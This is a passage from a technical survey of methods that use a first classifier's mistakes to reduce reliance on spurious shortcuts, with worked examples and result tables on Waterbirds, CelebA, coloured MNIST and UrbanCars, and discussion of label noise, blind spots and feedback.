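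If no layer has learned the feature, the network needs more training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove in a simplified model that ordinary training learns core and shortcut features together, but learns the shortcut faster if its correlation with the class is stronger. They also show that a common penalty against shortcuts, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, cannot make up for a core feature that the network has barely learned. Their method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), uses right and wrong predictions to add features without losing the old ones:

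1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Put the examples it classifies correctly into a retention set and the others into an augmentation set.
3. Attach a new final layer and continue training the whole network. Improve the new layer's results on whichever augmentation set has the highest loss, while keeping the old final layers accurate on their retention sets.
4. Repeat the split and the training until the network stops finding useful features, then average the final layers.

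In round k, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FeAT}} = \max_{i<k}\, \mathcal{L}_{D_i^a}(w_k \circ \varphi) + \lambda \sum_{i<k} \mathcal{L}_{D_i^r}(w_i \circ \varphi)$$

where φ stands for the layers that compute the representation, w_k is the new final layer, and w_i is the one from round i. D_i^a and D_i^r are that round's augmentation and retention sets. The full training set counts as the first augmentation set, and the first retention set is empty. The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the latest sets and final layer.

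Chen and colleagues tracked the method over three rounds on two-class coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does. In the test images, the usual relation between colour and label is reversed.

| Round | Training accuracy | Accuracy on retention set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

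The first-round network learned the colour and the second learned the digit. The third returned to the colour, probably because the second network's errors were mostly images with randomly changed labels, which the digit cannot predict. Those errors therefore no longer indicated the core feature, and using them undid the correction. The fall in retention accuracy can be used as a signal to stop, and measuring it requires no group labels.

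The second round's representation was also a better starting point for other methods. Training only the final layer with the penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization* reached 70.6% on this representation, compared with 59.8% on an ordinary one. The gains were much smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues tested the representations with DFR on five datasets, including CivilComments, satellite images and photographs of wild animals. FeAT beat ordinary training by at most 1.6 points, and the two were equal at 77.3% on CivilComments. On these datasets, ordinary training had already learned nearly everything in FeAT's representation that a new final layer could use.

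## When examples are misclassified for other reasons

Chen and colleagues' third round probably went wrong because most of the remaining errors were images with randomly changed labels. Every method that learns from mistakes faces a version of this problem. A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, but it can also misclassify an image because its label is wrong, the bird is small or blurred, or its class is rare. The error set mixes these cases, which affect training in different ways.

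### Wrong labels

Even the benchmarks contain label errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that Waterbirds has some mislabelled images and that coloured MNIST has 25% label noise by design.

Suppose there are two classes and the first model uses only the background. A share m of the images are minority images, and a fraction p of all labels, chosen at random, are flipped. The table compares the model's predictions with the labels.

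| Image | Label | Share of the data | Prediction matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Correct | (1 − m)(1 − p) | Yes |
| Majority | Flipped | (1 − m)p | No |
| Minority | Correct | m(1 − p) | No |
| Minority | Flipped | mp | Yes |

A minority image with a flipped label counts as correctly classified, because the wrong label matches the background. The error set therefore consists of correctly labelled minority images and mislabelled majority images. The minority's share of it is

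$$\frac{m(1-p)}{m(1-p) + (1-m)p}$$

If m and p are both 5%, this share is exactly one half. If m is 1% and p is 5%, it is about 16%.

Upweighting makes the problem worse. Among waterbirds on water, a fraction p have the label "landbird" and get λ copies each, while the rest get one. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones when λ is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at 10% noise and 4 at 20%. JTT used 50 to 100 copies on the image datasets. The second model then fits its training data best by reversing the shortcut, so it predicts "landbird" on water and "waterbird" on land.

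Noise can also be concentrated in the minority groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* tests this case with up to 60% of minority labels corrupted and the other groups left clean. If the first model used only the background, its error set would still contain only minority images, but fewer of them. At 60% corruption, only 20 of the 50 minority images in the imaginary set of 1,000 would remain in the error set, and the other 30 would look like majority images.

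Corruption can also be deliberate. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya, 2025) proves that, under some assumptions, a standard heuristic for finding minority examples cannot distinguish them from examples that an attacker has planted.

### Wrong labels in contrastive pairs

Flipping 5% of the labels in the imaginary dataset leaves about 24 waterbirds and 24 landbirds among the images on land labelled "waterbird". Correct-N-Contrast uses these images as candidate positives for a waterbird on water, so half of the time its loss pulls a landbird towards a waterbird, which brings the two classes together. The loss averages over positives outside the logarithm, so the most distant positives contribute most to it. These are likely to be the mislabelled landbirds, which share neither bird type nor background with the waterbird on water.

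The negatives are just as mixed. About 24 are landbirds on water, and another 24 are mislabelled waterbirds on water, which match the anchor in both bird and background. Suppose the network has learned to represent the bird, and the anchor has a similarity of 0.2 to the real landbirds and 0.95 to the mislabelled waterbirds. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss pushes each mislabelled waterbird away about 1,800 times as strongly as each landbird. This ratio grows as the network gets better at representing the bird.

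The experiments below test methods that reweight or retrain, so they do not measure how much this hurts a contrastive method in practice.

### Giving weight only to simple groups

One remedy is to limit which sets of examples can gain weight. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) trains a classifier together with a small weighting network, which takes an image's representation and label and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. The classifier minimises the weighted loss. The weighting network maximises

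$$\operatorname{mean}\; w(x,y)\,\big(\ell(h(x),y) - \eta\big) \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{complexity}(w)$$

where h is the classifier and η is a threshold. The first term gives high weights to examples whose loss exceeds the threshold. The second keeps the weighting rule simple, either by limiting how much information it uses about the image or by penalising large parameters. A background is easy to describe with a simple rule, whereas randomly mislabelled images have no feature in common, so the network should be unable to single them out.

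This argument has a gap because the weighting network also receives the label, and the simple rule "labelled waterbird, pictured on land" covers mislabelled landbirds as well as real waterbirds on land. The method still did much better than JTT when the researchers added random label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA, though they published the results only as curves. In a synthetic test, JTT mainly upweighted the mislabelled points and memorised them, while the constrained method upweighted only minority points.

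On clean data, the method does only slightly worse than JTT. The better of its two versions was 0.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 0.4 on CelebA and 0.5 on CivilComments. However, the method adds a second network and more settings to tune.

### Selecting uncertain examples

In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) select examples without using their labels. Their method, END, uses the entropy of the first model's prediction, −Σ p log p, which is high when the predicted probability is spread across the classes. The table uses invented probabilities to show why this might work.

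| Image labelled "waterbird" | Probability of "waterbird" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Landbird on land (wrong label) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The mislabelled landbird has the highest loss, but the waterbird on land has the highest entropy.

Oh and colleagues prove two results for a linear model with many features. If a fraction p of all examples are mislabelled, then among the fraction θ with the highest error, the mislabelled share is at least about min(1, p/θ). With 10% noise, nearly all of the 10% of examples with the highest error are therefore mislabelled. Among the most uncertain examples, the mislabelled share is no higher than in the whole dataset.

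The method needs a different kind of first model from JTT's. A model that used only the background would be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, and its entropy would be low. END therefore trains its first model to be less confident:

1. Train with the loss 2 − 2p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. This is twice the generalised cross-entropy with q = 1, so examples that the model finds implausible have little influence.
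2. Add a penalty for confident predictions.
3. Add random noise to the parameter updates, save the network at several points, and average the saved networks' predictions.
4. Select the examples with unusually high entropy and add many copies of them to the second model's training data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with different amounts of random label noise. Spread Spurious Attribute is a method that predicts group labels from a small labelled set.

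| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds: JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds: Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds: Spread Spurious Attribute | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds: END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA: ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
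| CelebA: JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA: Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA: Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| CelebA: END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5% at 20% noise and 10.7% at 30%, far worse than guessing. A reversed shortcut would produce accuracy this low. If the average weights each group by its share of the training set, as is usual for Waterbirds, a fully reversed classifier would score 5%.

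Noise did little harm to Learning from Failure on Waterbirds because the method barely improved on ordinary training even without noise. Oh and colleagues set its q to 0.001, which makes its first model's loss almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy.

On clean data, END's worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below JTT's on Waterbirds and 0.4 points above it on CelebA. It was 6 to 7 points below that of Spread Spurious Attribute.

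Selecting by entropy provides most of the protection. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, a version without the special loss or the confidence penalty reached 71.6% accuracy. Adding only the special loss lowered this to 57.0%, and adding only the penalty lowered it to 45.9%. On CelebA, however, the special loss alone raised accuracy from 61.1% to 75.7%, close to the complete method's 77.8%. The effect of the special loss therefore depends on the dataset, which makes the method harder to tune for a new one.

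Random flips are also artificial noise. In a test with real measurement errors, Oh and colleagues predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one dataset, the mean squared error in the worst group was 0.86 with ordinary training, 1.20 when they added copies of the highest-loss examples, and 0.79 with a version of END. END's improvement over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs, but adding copies of the highest-loss examples clearly did not help.

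### Cleaning the labels first

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) explains why training the first model with a loss that tolerates wrong labels isn't enough to keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. A robust first model classifies a mislabelled landbird as a landbird, so its prediction disagrees with the label and the image counts as an error.

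They tested this with RAD, which fits a heavily regularised final layer, upweights the examples that layer gets wrong, and trains a new final layer. With a noise-robust loss in the first step, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 80.7% at 10% noise to 46.5% at 20%. On coloured MNIST, the same increase in noise lowered it from 90.6% to 47.2%, although ordinary RAD still scored 89.5% at 20% noise.

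Their own remedy is to correct the labels before building the error set. They replace each image's label with the most common label among the k images with the closest representations. If all the neighbours belong to the same class as the image and 20% of their labels are wrong at random, the majority label is wrong about 5.8% of the time with 5 neighbours, 1.2% with 11 and 0.1% with 21. Noisier labels therefore require more neighbours, as long as the additional ones still belong to the right class.

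Stromberg and colleagues combined this step with RAD and with a version of SELF that retrains the final layer only on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds: RAD after cleaning | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
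| Waterbirds: SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds: SELF after cleaning | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA: RAD after cleaning | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA: SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA: SELF after cleaning | 83.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

SELF fails so badly on Waterbirds because the examples with the highest loss are the most likely to be mislabelled. Loss-based feature reweighting, which also favours confident errors, should have the same weakness.

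The first column gives little evidence of how much cleaning can harm results on clean data. When there was no noise, Stromberg and colleagues fixed k at 1, and the nearly unchanged results suggest that the vote altered few labels. The experiments do not show what would happen if someone who didn't know the noise rate used 11 or 21 neighbours on a clean dataset.

The vote can also relabel the real exceptions. A waterbird on land keeps its label only if enough of its neighbours are waterbirds, but the Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds there. If the representation encodes the background strongly, the vote will relabel those waterbirds as landbirds. Stromberg and colleagues avoided much of this risk on Waterbirds by using its validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. CelebA's validation set has few blond men, so the good results there are more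 reassuring. Both tests also used a network that had been trained on clean labels, whereas END was exposed to noise throughout training. END's lower scores therefore do not show that it is the worse method.

If some group labels are available, reweighting can avoid mislabelled examples directly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a carefully checked, group-labelled set to choose weights for the remaining data. It gave nearly all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. However, this requires the labelling that methods based on a classifier's mistakes are meant to avoid.

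### Hard examples

Suppose the first model mistakes a waterbird on water for a landbird because the image is blurred. Extra copies of the image don't mislead the second model, since the label is correct, but they take training weight away from examples that would counter the shortcut. The image can do more harm in a contrastive loss, where it becomes a positive for other waterbirds on water, because encoding the water then helps to bring their representations together.

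Researchers often measure an example's difficulty with a single score, such as EL2N, the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, usually measured early in training. Fazla and Hashemi argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that such scores mostly measure the shortcut, because the network learns it first. On Waterbirds, removing the background changed an image's EL2N score considerably, and minority images consistently had higher scores than majority images.

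Their method instead gives each example two scores. It first trains a shortcut model f_s briefly, with more weight on low-loss examples, then freezes it and trains a core model f_c with the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\; f_c(x) + \log f_s(x)\big)$$

The added term already accounts for what the shortcut predicts, as in Hong and Yang's bias-balanced loss, so the core model has to learn something else. An example's shortcut score is its average loss under f_s over the course of training, and its core score is its average loss under f_c alone. Ideally, the scores would look like this:

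| Image | Shortcut score | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear waterbird on water | Low | Low |
| Blurred waterbird on water | Low | High |
| Clear waterbird on land | High | Low |
| Blurred waterbird on land | High | High |
| Landbird on land labelled "waterbird" | High | High |

To check the scores, Fazla and Hashemi trained separate models on pictures of only the birds and only the backgrounds. The shortcut scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the background model's average losses and 0.57 to the bird model's. Since losses are never negative, even unrelated scores can have a fairly high cosine similarity, so the difference between the two similarities matters more than either number. The difference was smaller for a shortcut model trained with generalised cross-entropy, whose scores had similarities of 0.77 and 0.64.

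They then used the scores to choose 10% of each training set. The method first takes examples with high shortcut scores, then fills the remaining places with examples from across the range of core scores, or with the lowest-scoring ones for coloured MNIST. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network with balanced class weights. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut, and this version of UrbanCars has only the background shortcut.

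| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10% with lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| 10% with highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen with both scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Keeping the hardest images worked well on Waterbirds but did worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars. The images kept from those two datasets may have included so many exceptions that the shortcut reversed, or too many images that were hard for other reasons, and a single score isn't enough to tell which.

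The core score's contribution is less clear. When the researchers used true group labels to find the exceptions, choosing the other images by core score instead of at random raised accuracy on coloured MNIST from 71.7% to 88.3%. It raised accuracy on UrbanCars by only 1.2 points and lowered it on Waterbirds by 0.6 points. Most of the improvement on those two datasets therefore came from keeping the exceptions and discarding most of the majority.

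The full method lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.3% to 85.0% on MetaShift, but raised it on the other two datasets. The method also remains vulnerable to wrong labels, because it picks at random from the examples with high shortcut scores without checking their core scores. It would therefore select mislabelled landbirds along with real waterbirds on land.

### Rare classes

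A first model can also make errors because it is biased toward the common class, as JTT's first model was on CivilComments. If a first model labelled every comment "non-toxic", Correct-N-Contrast would have no positives, because all the comments in a class would have the same prediction.

In JTT, upweighting such errors mostly balances the classes. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* includes a comparison with a baseline that only balances the classes, without training a first model.

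| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Equal weight for each class | 85.8% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |

The class-balancing baseline achieved 95% of JTT's gain on Waterbirds, 97% on CelebA and 86% on CivilComments. A gain over ordinary training is therefore poor evidence that a method has used a model's errors to find a shortcut, unless the method also beats class balancing. Fazla and Hashemi balance the classes for the first model as well, which makes its errors less likely to reflect class size.

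### Checking an error set

The most direct check is to count the wrong labels in a random sample of the misclassified examples from each class. With 50 examples, an estimate that half are mislabelled has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The count can also help set a limit on upweighting. If about 3% of the whole dataset is both misclassified and mislabelled, p is roughly 3%, and more than about 32 copies could reverse the shortcut. It is also useful to sample the correctly classified examples, since mislabelled exceptions can be among them.

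Training the first model several times with different random seeds shows which errors are accidental. An image that only one of five models misclassifies is weak evidence of a shortcut, and BiasEnsemble's vote uses the same idea. However, the models will tend to misclassify both a mislabelled landbird and a correctly labelled waterbird on land every time, so agreement between seeds cannot distinguish the two.

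Neighbours can help with that distinction. If nearly all the images closest to a misclassified "waterbird" have the label "landbird", the label may be wrong. But Fazla and Hashemi found pairs of Waterbirds images that a trained ResNet-50 and CLIP both represented as very similar, mainly because of their backgrounds, even though the birds looked quite different. The test is therefore worth trying on a few known exceptions first. If their neighbours also have the other label, automatic relabelling would erase the examples the method needs, so a person should check the flagged images instead.

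## How the first model's errors can be reinforced

Even if every label is correct, the first model's mistakes can mislead a second model trained on them. The mistakes may not reveal a shortcut, and if the first model relied on the core feature, they may steer the second model away from it. If a model supplies its own error set while it trains, its current mistakes determine what it learns next.

### Blind spots

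Suppose all 500 waterbirds in the imaginary dataset have a photo agency's watermark and none of the 500 landbirds do. The backgrounds match the birds 95% of the time, as before. If the first model uses the watermark, it makes no mistakes, so its error set is empty. If it uses the background instead, it misclassifies 50 birds, but the correctly classified and misclassified waterbirds all have the watermark, so the watermark looks like a core feature.

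Correcting for the background can then make the network rely more on the watermark. In Correct-N-Contrast, the watermark is on a waterbird anchor and all its positives but on none of its negatives, so a network can achieve a low loss by representing only the watermark. In JTT, the extra copies of the 50 birds make the background useless for predicting the class, but the watermark still predicts it and is easy to learn.

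A core feature that predicts every label does not prevent this. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on data where the core feature, of size a, and several shortcuts, of sizes b₁, b₂ and so on, all predict every label. The classifier's weights become proportional to these sizes. When all the shortcuts contradict the core feature, the classifier is right only if

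$$a^2 > \sum_j b_j^2$$

A watermark only 1.1 times as prominent as the bird would therefore decide the prediction.

A second shortcut can also stay hidden when it has exceptions. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The background and the object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. A first model that used only the background would misclassify the 5% of cars with an unusual background. The usual object appears beside 95% of the cars in both the misclassified and correctly classified sets, so comparing the sets would not reveal the object shortcut. In Correct-N-Contrast's pairs, the object would distinguish a positive from a negative about 90% of the time.

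Li and colleagues tested JTT and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). EIIL splits the training data into groups on which an ordinary model behaves as differently as possible, then trains a second model to be robust across them. The researchers stopped training the first model after one or two epochs. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from its level on the training mix when the background, the object or both were unusual.

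| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Each method reduced one drop and increased the other, and training the first model for one more epoch reversed which drop shrank and which grew. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the shortcuts. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions on images without the correlations matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 70%. This explains the one-epoch results well but the two-epoch results less well, because errors after two epochs should reveal both shortcuts about equally.

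A larger drop for unusual objects does not prove that the network relies on the object more. In another version of Alavi's linear model, the features have exceptions and fixed strengths. The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right class and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the result is positive. For example, the car could have a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

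| Test image | With the background shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Unusual background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Unusual object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both unusual | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing the background shortcut makes the classifier fail on cars with an unusual object. The object's strength is still 2.5, but the background no longer helps to outweigh it. However, the lowest result rises from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut can harm particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since the drop for cars with both features unusual became smaller in every row of Li and colleagues' table.

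Alavi also tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. The theory and this test involve editing images, not learning from mistakes, but reweighting that balances the backgrounds should have a similar effect.

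When a dataset has more shortcuts, it may contain none of the examples that a method needs. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, to 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Each matched the class 95% of the time. The expected number of training images that contradict all four is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so there is usually no such image to upweight. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 34.4% for group DRO and 70.9% for training on images in which all four shortcuts had been randomised.

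### Inversion

Now suppose the first model recognises birds by their shape and ignores the background. It misclassifies 25 waterbirds that are shaped like landbirds and 25 landbirds that are shaped like waterbirds. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as a model that uses only the background, so we can't tell the two models apart by accuracy alone.

Correct-N-Contrast would take a typical waterbird as an anchor, the oddly shaped waterbirds as positives and the landbirds with a waterbird's shape as negatives. Representing the shape would increase the loss, while representing the background would reduce it. The background matches the class for 95% of both the positives and the negatives, so it separates a positive from a negative about 90% of the time. The second model would therefore learn to ignore the shape, which is the core feature, and use the background, which is the shortcut.

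Upweighting has the same effect. With 19 copies of each misclassified bird, half of the birds with a waterbird's shape are landbirds. Shape then no longer predicts the class, but the background still predicts it correctly 95% of the time.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) measured this on two versions of coloured MNIST. In one, the digit is the core feature and the colour is the shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. In both training sets, the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and the digit 75% of the time. In the test images, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy. The last method, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, also receives labels that divide the training data into two environments, or sources, that differ in how reliable the shortcut is.

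| Method | Digit is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (uses environment labels) | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The ordinary model relies mostly on colour in both cases. EIIL corrects for that reliance, which is right in the first case but makes the classifier much worse in the second, where colour is the core feature. Learning from Failure had smaller effects in both cases, but it also made the classifier worse in the second.

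Inversion may also explain why Learning from Failure did so much worse than ordinary training on coloured MNIST when 20% of the images were exceptions. Its first model had probably learned the digits.

### What the training data cannot show

The two training sets in Lin and colleagues' experiment have the same statistics.

| Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
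| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes can produce these shares. In the first, the digit determines the label, except that 25% of the labels are flipped at random. Someone then colours the images so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, the colour determines the label, except that 15% of the labels are flipped, and the digit matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In both cases, the digit matches the label 75% of the time on average and the colour 85%. Multiplying these averages gives the same table, with both the digit and the colour matching the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the images.

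A method that receives only images and labels cannot distinguish the two cases, so whatever rule it learns will fail in at least one of them, even with more images of the same kind. Knowing which half each image came from would help, because the core feature is equally reliable in both halves and the shortcut is not.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any training distribution of this kind in which the shortcut is related to the label, another process with a different set of core features could have produced the same data. Every method that learns from mistakes therefore depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm, usually that the first model relies mainly on the shortcut. The theorem doesn't show that this assumption is often wrong, and the earlier experiments on learning order suggest that it is reasonable when the shortcut is a background or colour that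 is easier to learn than the real task.

### Partly wrong predictions

A first model can rely on the shortcut but also make mistakes unrelated to it. Zhang and colleagues tested how well Correct-N-Contrast and JTT tolerate such mistakes on their five-class coloured MNIST. They gave both methods the true colours in place of a first model's predictions, after replacing each colour at random with probability p.

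At most 0.5% of the training images, or about 240 of 48,000, are in a minority group. Replacing 1% of the predictions affects about 480 images, which adds roughly two false errors for every real one. The second column gives the minority's share of the error set, estimated this way.

| Predictions replaced | Minority share of error set (estimate) | Correct-N-Contrast: worst group | JTT: worst group |
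|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 76.5% | 70.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |

Correct-N-Contrast lost 4.1 points at 1% noise and JTT lost 8.2. Correct-N-Contrast scored higher than JTT at every noise level, but no single gap is conclusive because the standard deviations were 4 to 7 points once noise was present. Even at 25% noise, both methods scored far higher than ordinary training, which scored 0% on this dataset.

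The test is probably too favourable to both methods, because the false errors are random and share no feature. A real first model might misclassify all the small birds, or all the birds in fog. The second model would then receive many examples that support the same wrong conclusion, and their effects would not average out.

### Feedback

Suppose JTT kept updating its error set from the model it was training. In the imaginary dataset, 19 copies of each of the 50 minority images make the background useless for predicting the class, so the model learns about the birds and starts to classify those images correctly. At the next update, those images leave the error set and lose their extra copies. The background then predicts the class 95% of the time again, and the model can start using it again.

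Liu and colleagues trained a first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set with the second model's training errors at regular intervals. They retuned all the settings for each interval.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| No updates (main result) | 86.7% | 93.3% |

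Updating the error set frequently clearly hurt performance on this dataset. But updating every 20 epochs was worse than every 10, and updating every 50 was slightly better than never updating, although the main result used a first model trained for 60 epochs. The experiment therefore does not show that an error set must stay fixed. It also does not show why frequent updates do harm, because Liu and colleagues did not report which groups the updated sets contained. The changes in the training data might simply have made training unstable. Liu and colleagues leave the question for future work.

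Just Train Twice (JTT) compares its method with CVaR DRO, which at every step trains on the examples with the highest current loss. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO used the top 20%. At some points in training, these examples included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land, no better than choosing images at random. JTT's fixed set included nearly 90% of them. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, about 11 points below JTT's. This supports the idea that the selection drifts away from the minority, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

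If a model trains on its own guesses as though they were correct labels, a confident wrong guess makes it more confident in the same error. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) encountered it in *Spread Spurious Attribute* when they trained a network to guess the gender of people in CelebA from 993 labelled photographs, which included only eight blond men. The network also trained on its own guesses for unlabelled photographs whenever its confidence passed a fixed threshold.

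Training on these guesses improved the network's accuracy on blond women from 96.3% to 98.4%, and on dark-haired people of both genders by more than 4 points, but its accuracy on blond men fell from 68.7% to 67.8%. The network had confidently labelled 15,344 blond people as women, and it then trained on those labels as if they were correct. The data contained only 15,240 blond women, so at least 104 of these labels were wrong.

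The fall of 0.9 points is small, and with twice as many labelled photographs, training on guesses improved results for blond men too. A second test gives stronger evidence. It used photographs from ten classes, with 100 times as many labelled examples of the most common class as of the rarest. Training on confident guesses raised the average of the class accuracies from 42.1% to 65.6% but did little for the weakest classes. The geometric mean of the accuracies, which is low if any class does very badly, rose only from 25.5% to 26.8%.

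Both tests involve guessed labels rather than error sets. A contrastive method that chose its pairs from the current model's predictions could reinforce errors in the same way, because a wrong guess about an image's background would determine which other images the model pulled towards it.

### Safeguards and their limits

JTT and Correct-N-Contrast freeze the first model's predictions, which prevents feedback but doesn't address blind spots or inversion. Any errors in those predictions remain throughout the second model's training.

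Using the first model's predictions only on held-out examples avoids memorisation, and rotating the held-out part covers every example but requires training several models. However, the held-out part comes from the same source as the rest, so a watermark on every waterbird in one part is also on every waterbird in the other, and only data from a different source could expose it.

BiasEnsemble's vote among several first models removes accidental errors, but the models can still all make the same mistakes. The UrbanCars results suggest that models stopped at different points in training would add more information, since their errors led to different corrections. Voting might discard a shortcut that only one model's errors revealed, so it could be the wrong way to combine these models.

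Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, looks for shortcuts in successive rounds instead. It uses AI models to describe how misclassified images differ from confidently classified ones, edits images to change the suspected feature, and checks whether these edits change the classifier's output more than comparable irrelevant edits do. In one run on Waterbirds with watermarks, the method found the watermark only in the second round, after dealing with the background. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with the benchmark's own exact edits but only 72.0% with automatically generated ones, about the same as JTT's 71.2% in that comparison. The method also has a language model discard suspected features that belong to the object itself. This step requires outside knowledge of which features are core, and Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that the training data cannot supply it.

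#### Agreement across representation spaces

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* proposes a method called CHORD, which looks for evidence in networks other than the one it corrects. A waterbird on land may be hard to separate from a merely unusual waterbird in one network's representation but easy to separate in another's. CHORD has five steps:

1. Represent the same images with the original network and several pretrained ones, all frozen. Each representation is called a view.
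2. Split each class in every view by nearest class average, as NSF does. The images closer to another class's average are outliers.
3. Apply each split to the original network's representation, and learn a scaling of its dimensions as in NSF.
4. Keep an outlier only if it is also an outlier in the original representation and the scaling moves it back to its own class.
5. Retrain the final layer, drawing half of each batch from the images that passed this test.

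In the last step, image i has the sampling weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v:\, i \in R_v} \frac{1}{K_v\, n_v(y_i)}$$

where V is the set of views that contributed images, R_v the images kept from view v, K_v the number of classes among them, and n_v(y_i) the number that share image i's class. Suppose there are four views, each with images from both classes and 25 waterbirds. A waterbird that three views selected has a weight of 0.015, and one that a single view selected has 0.005.

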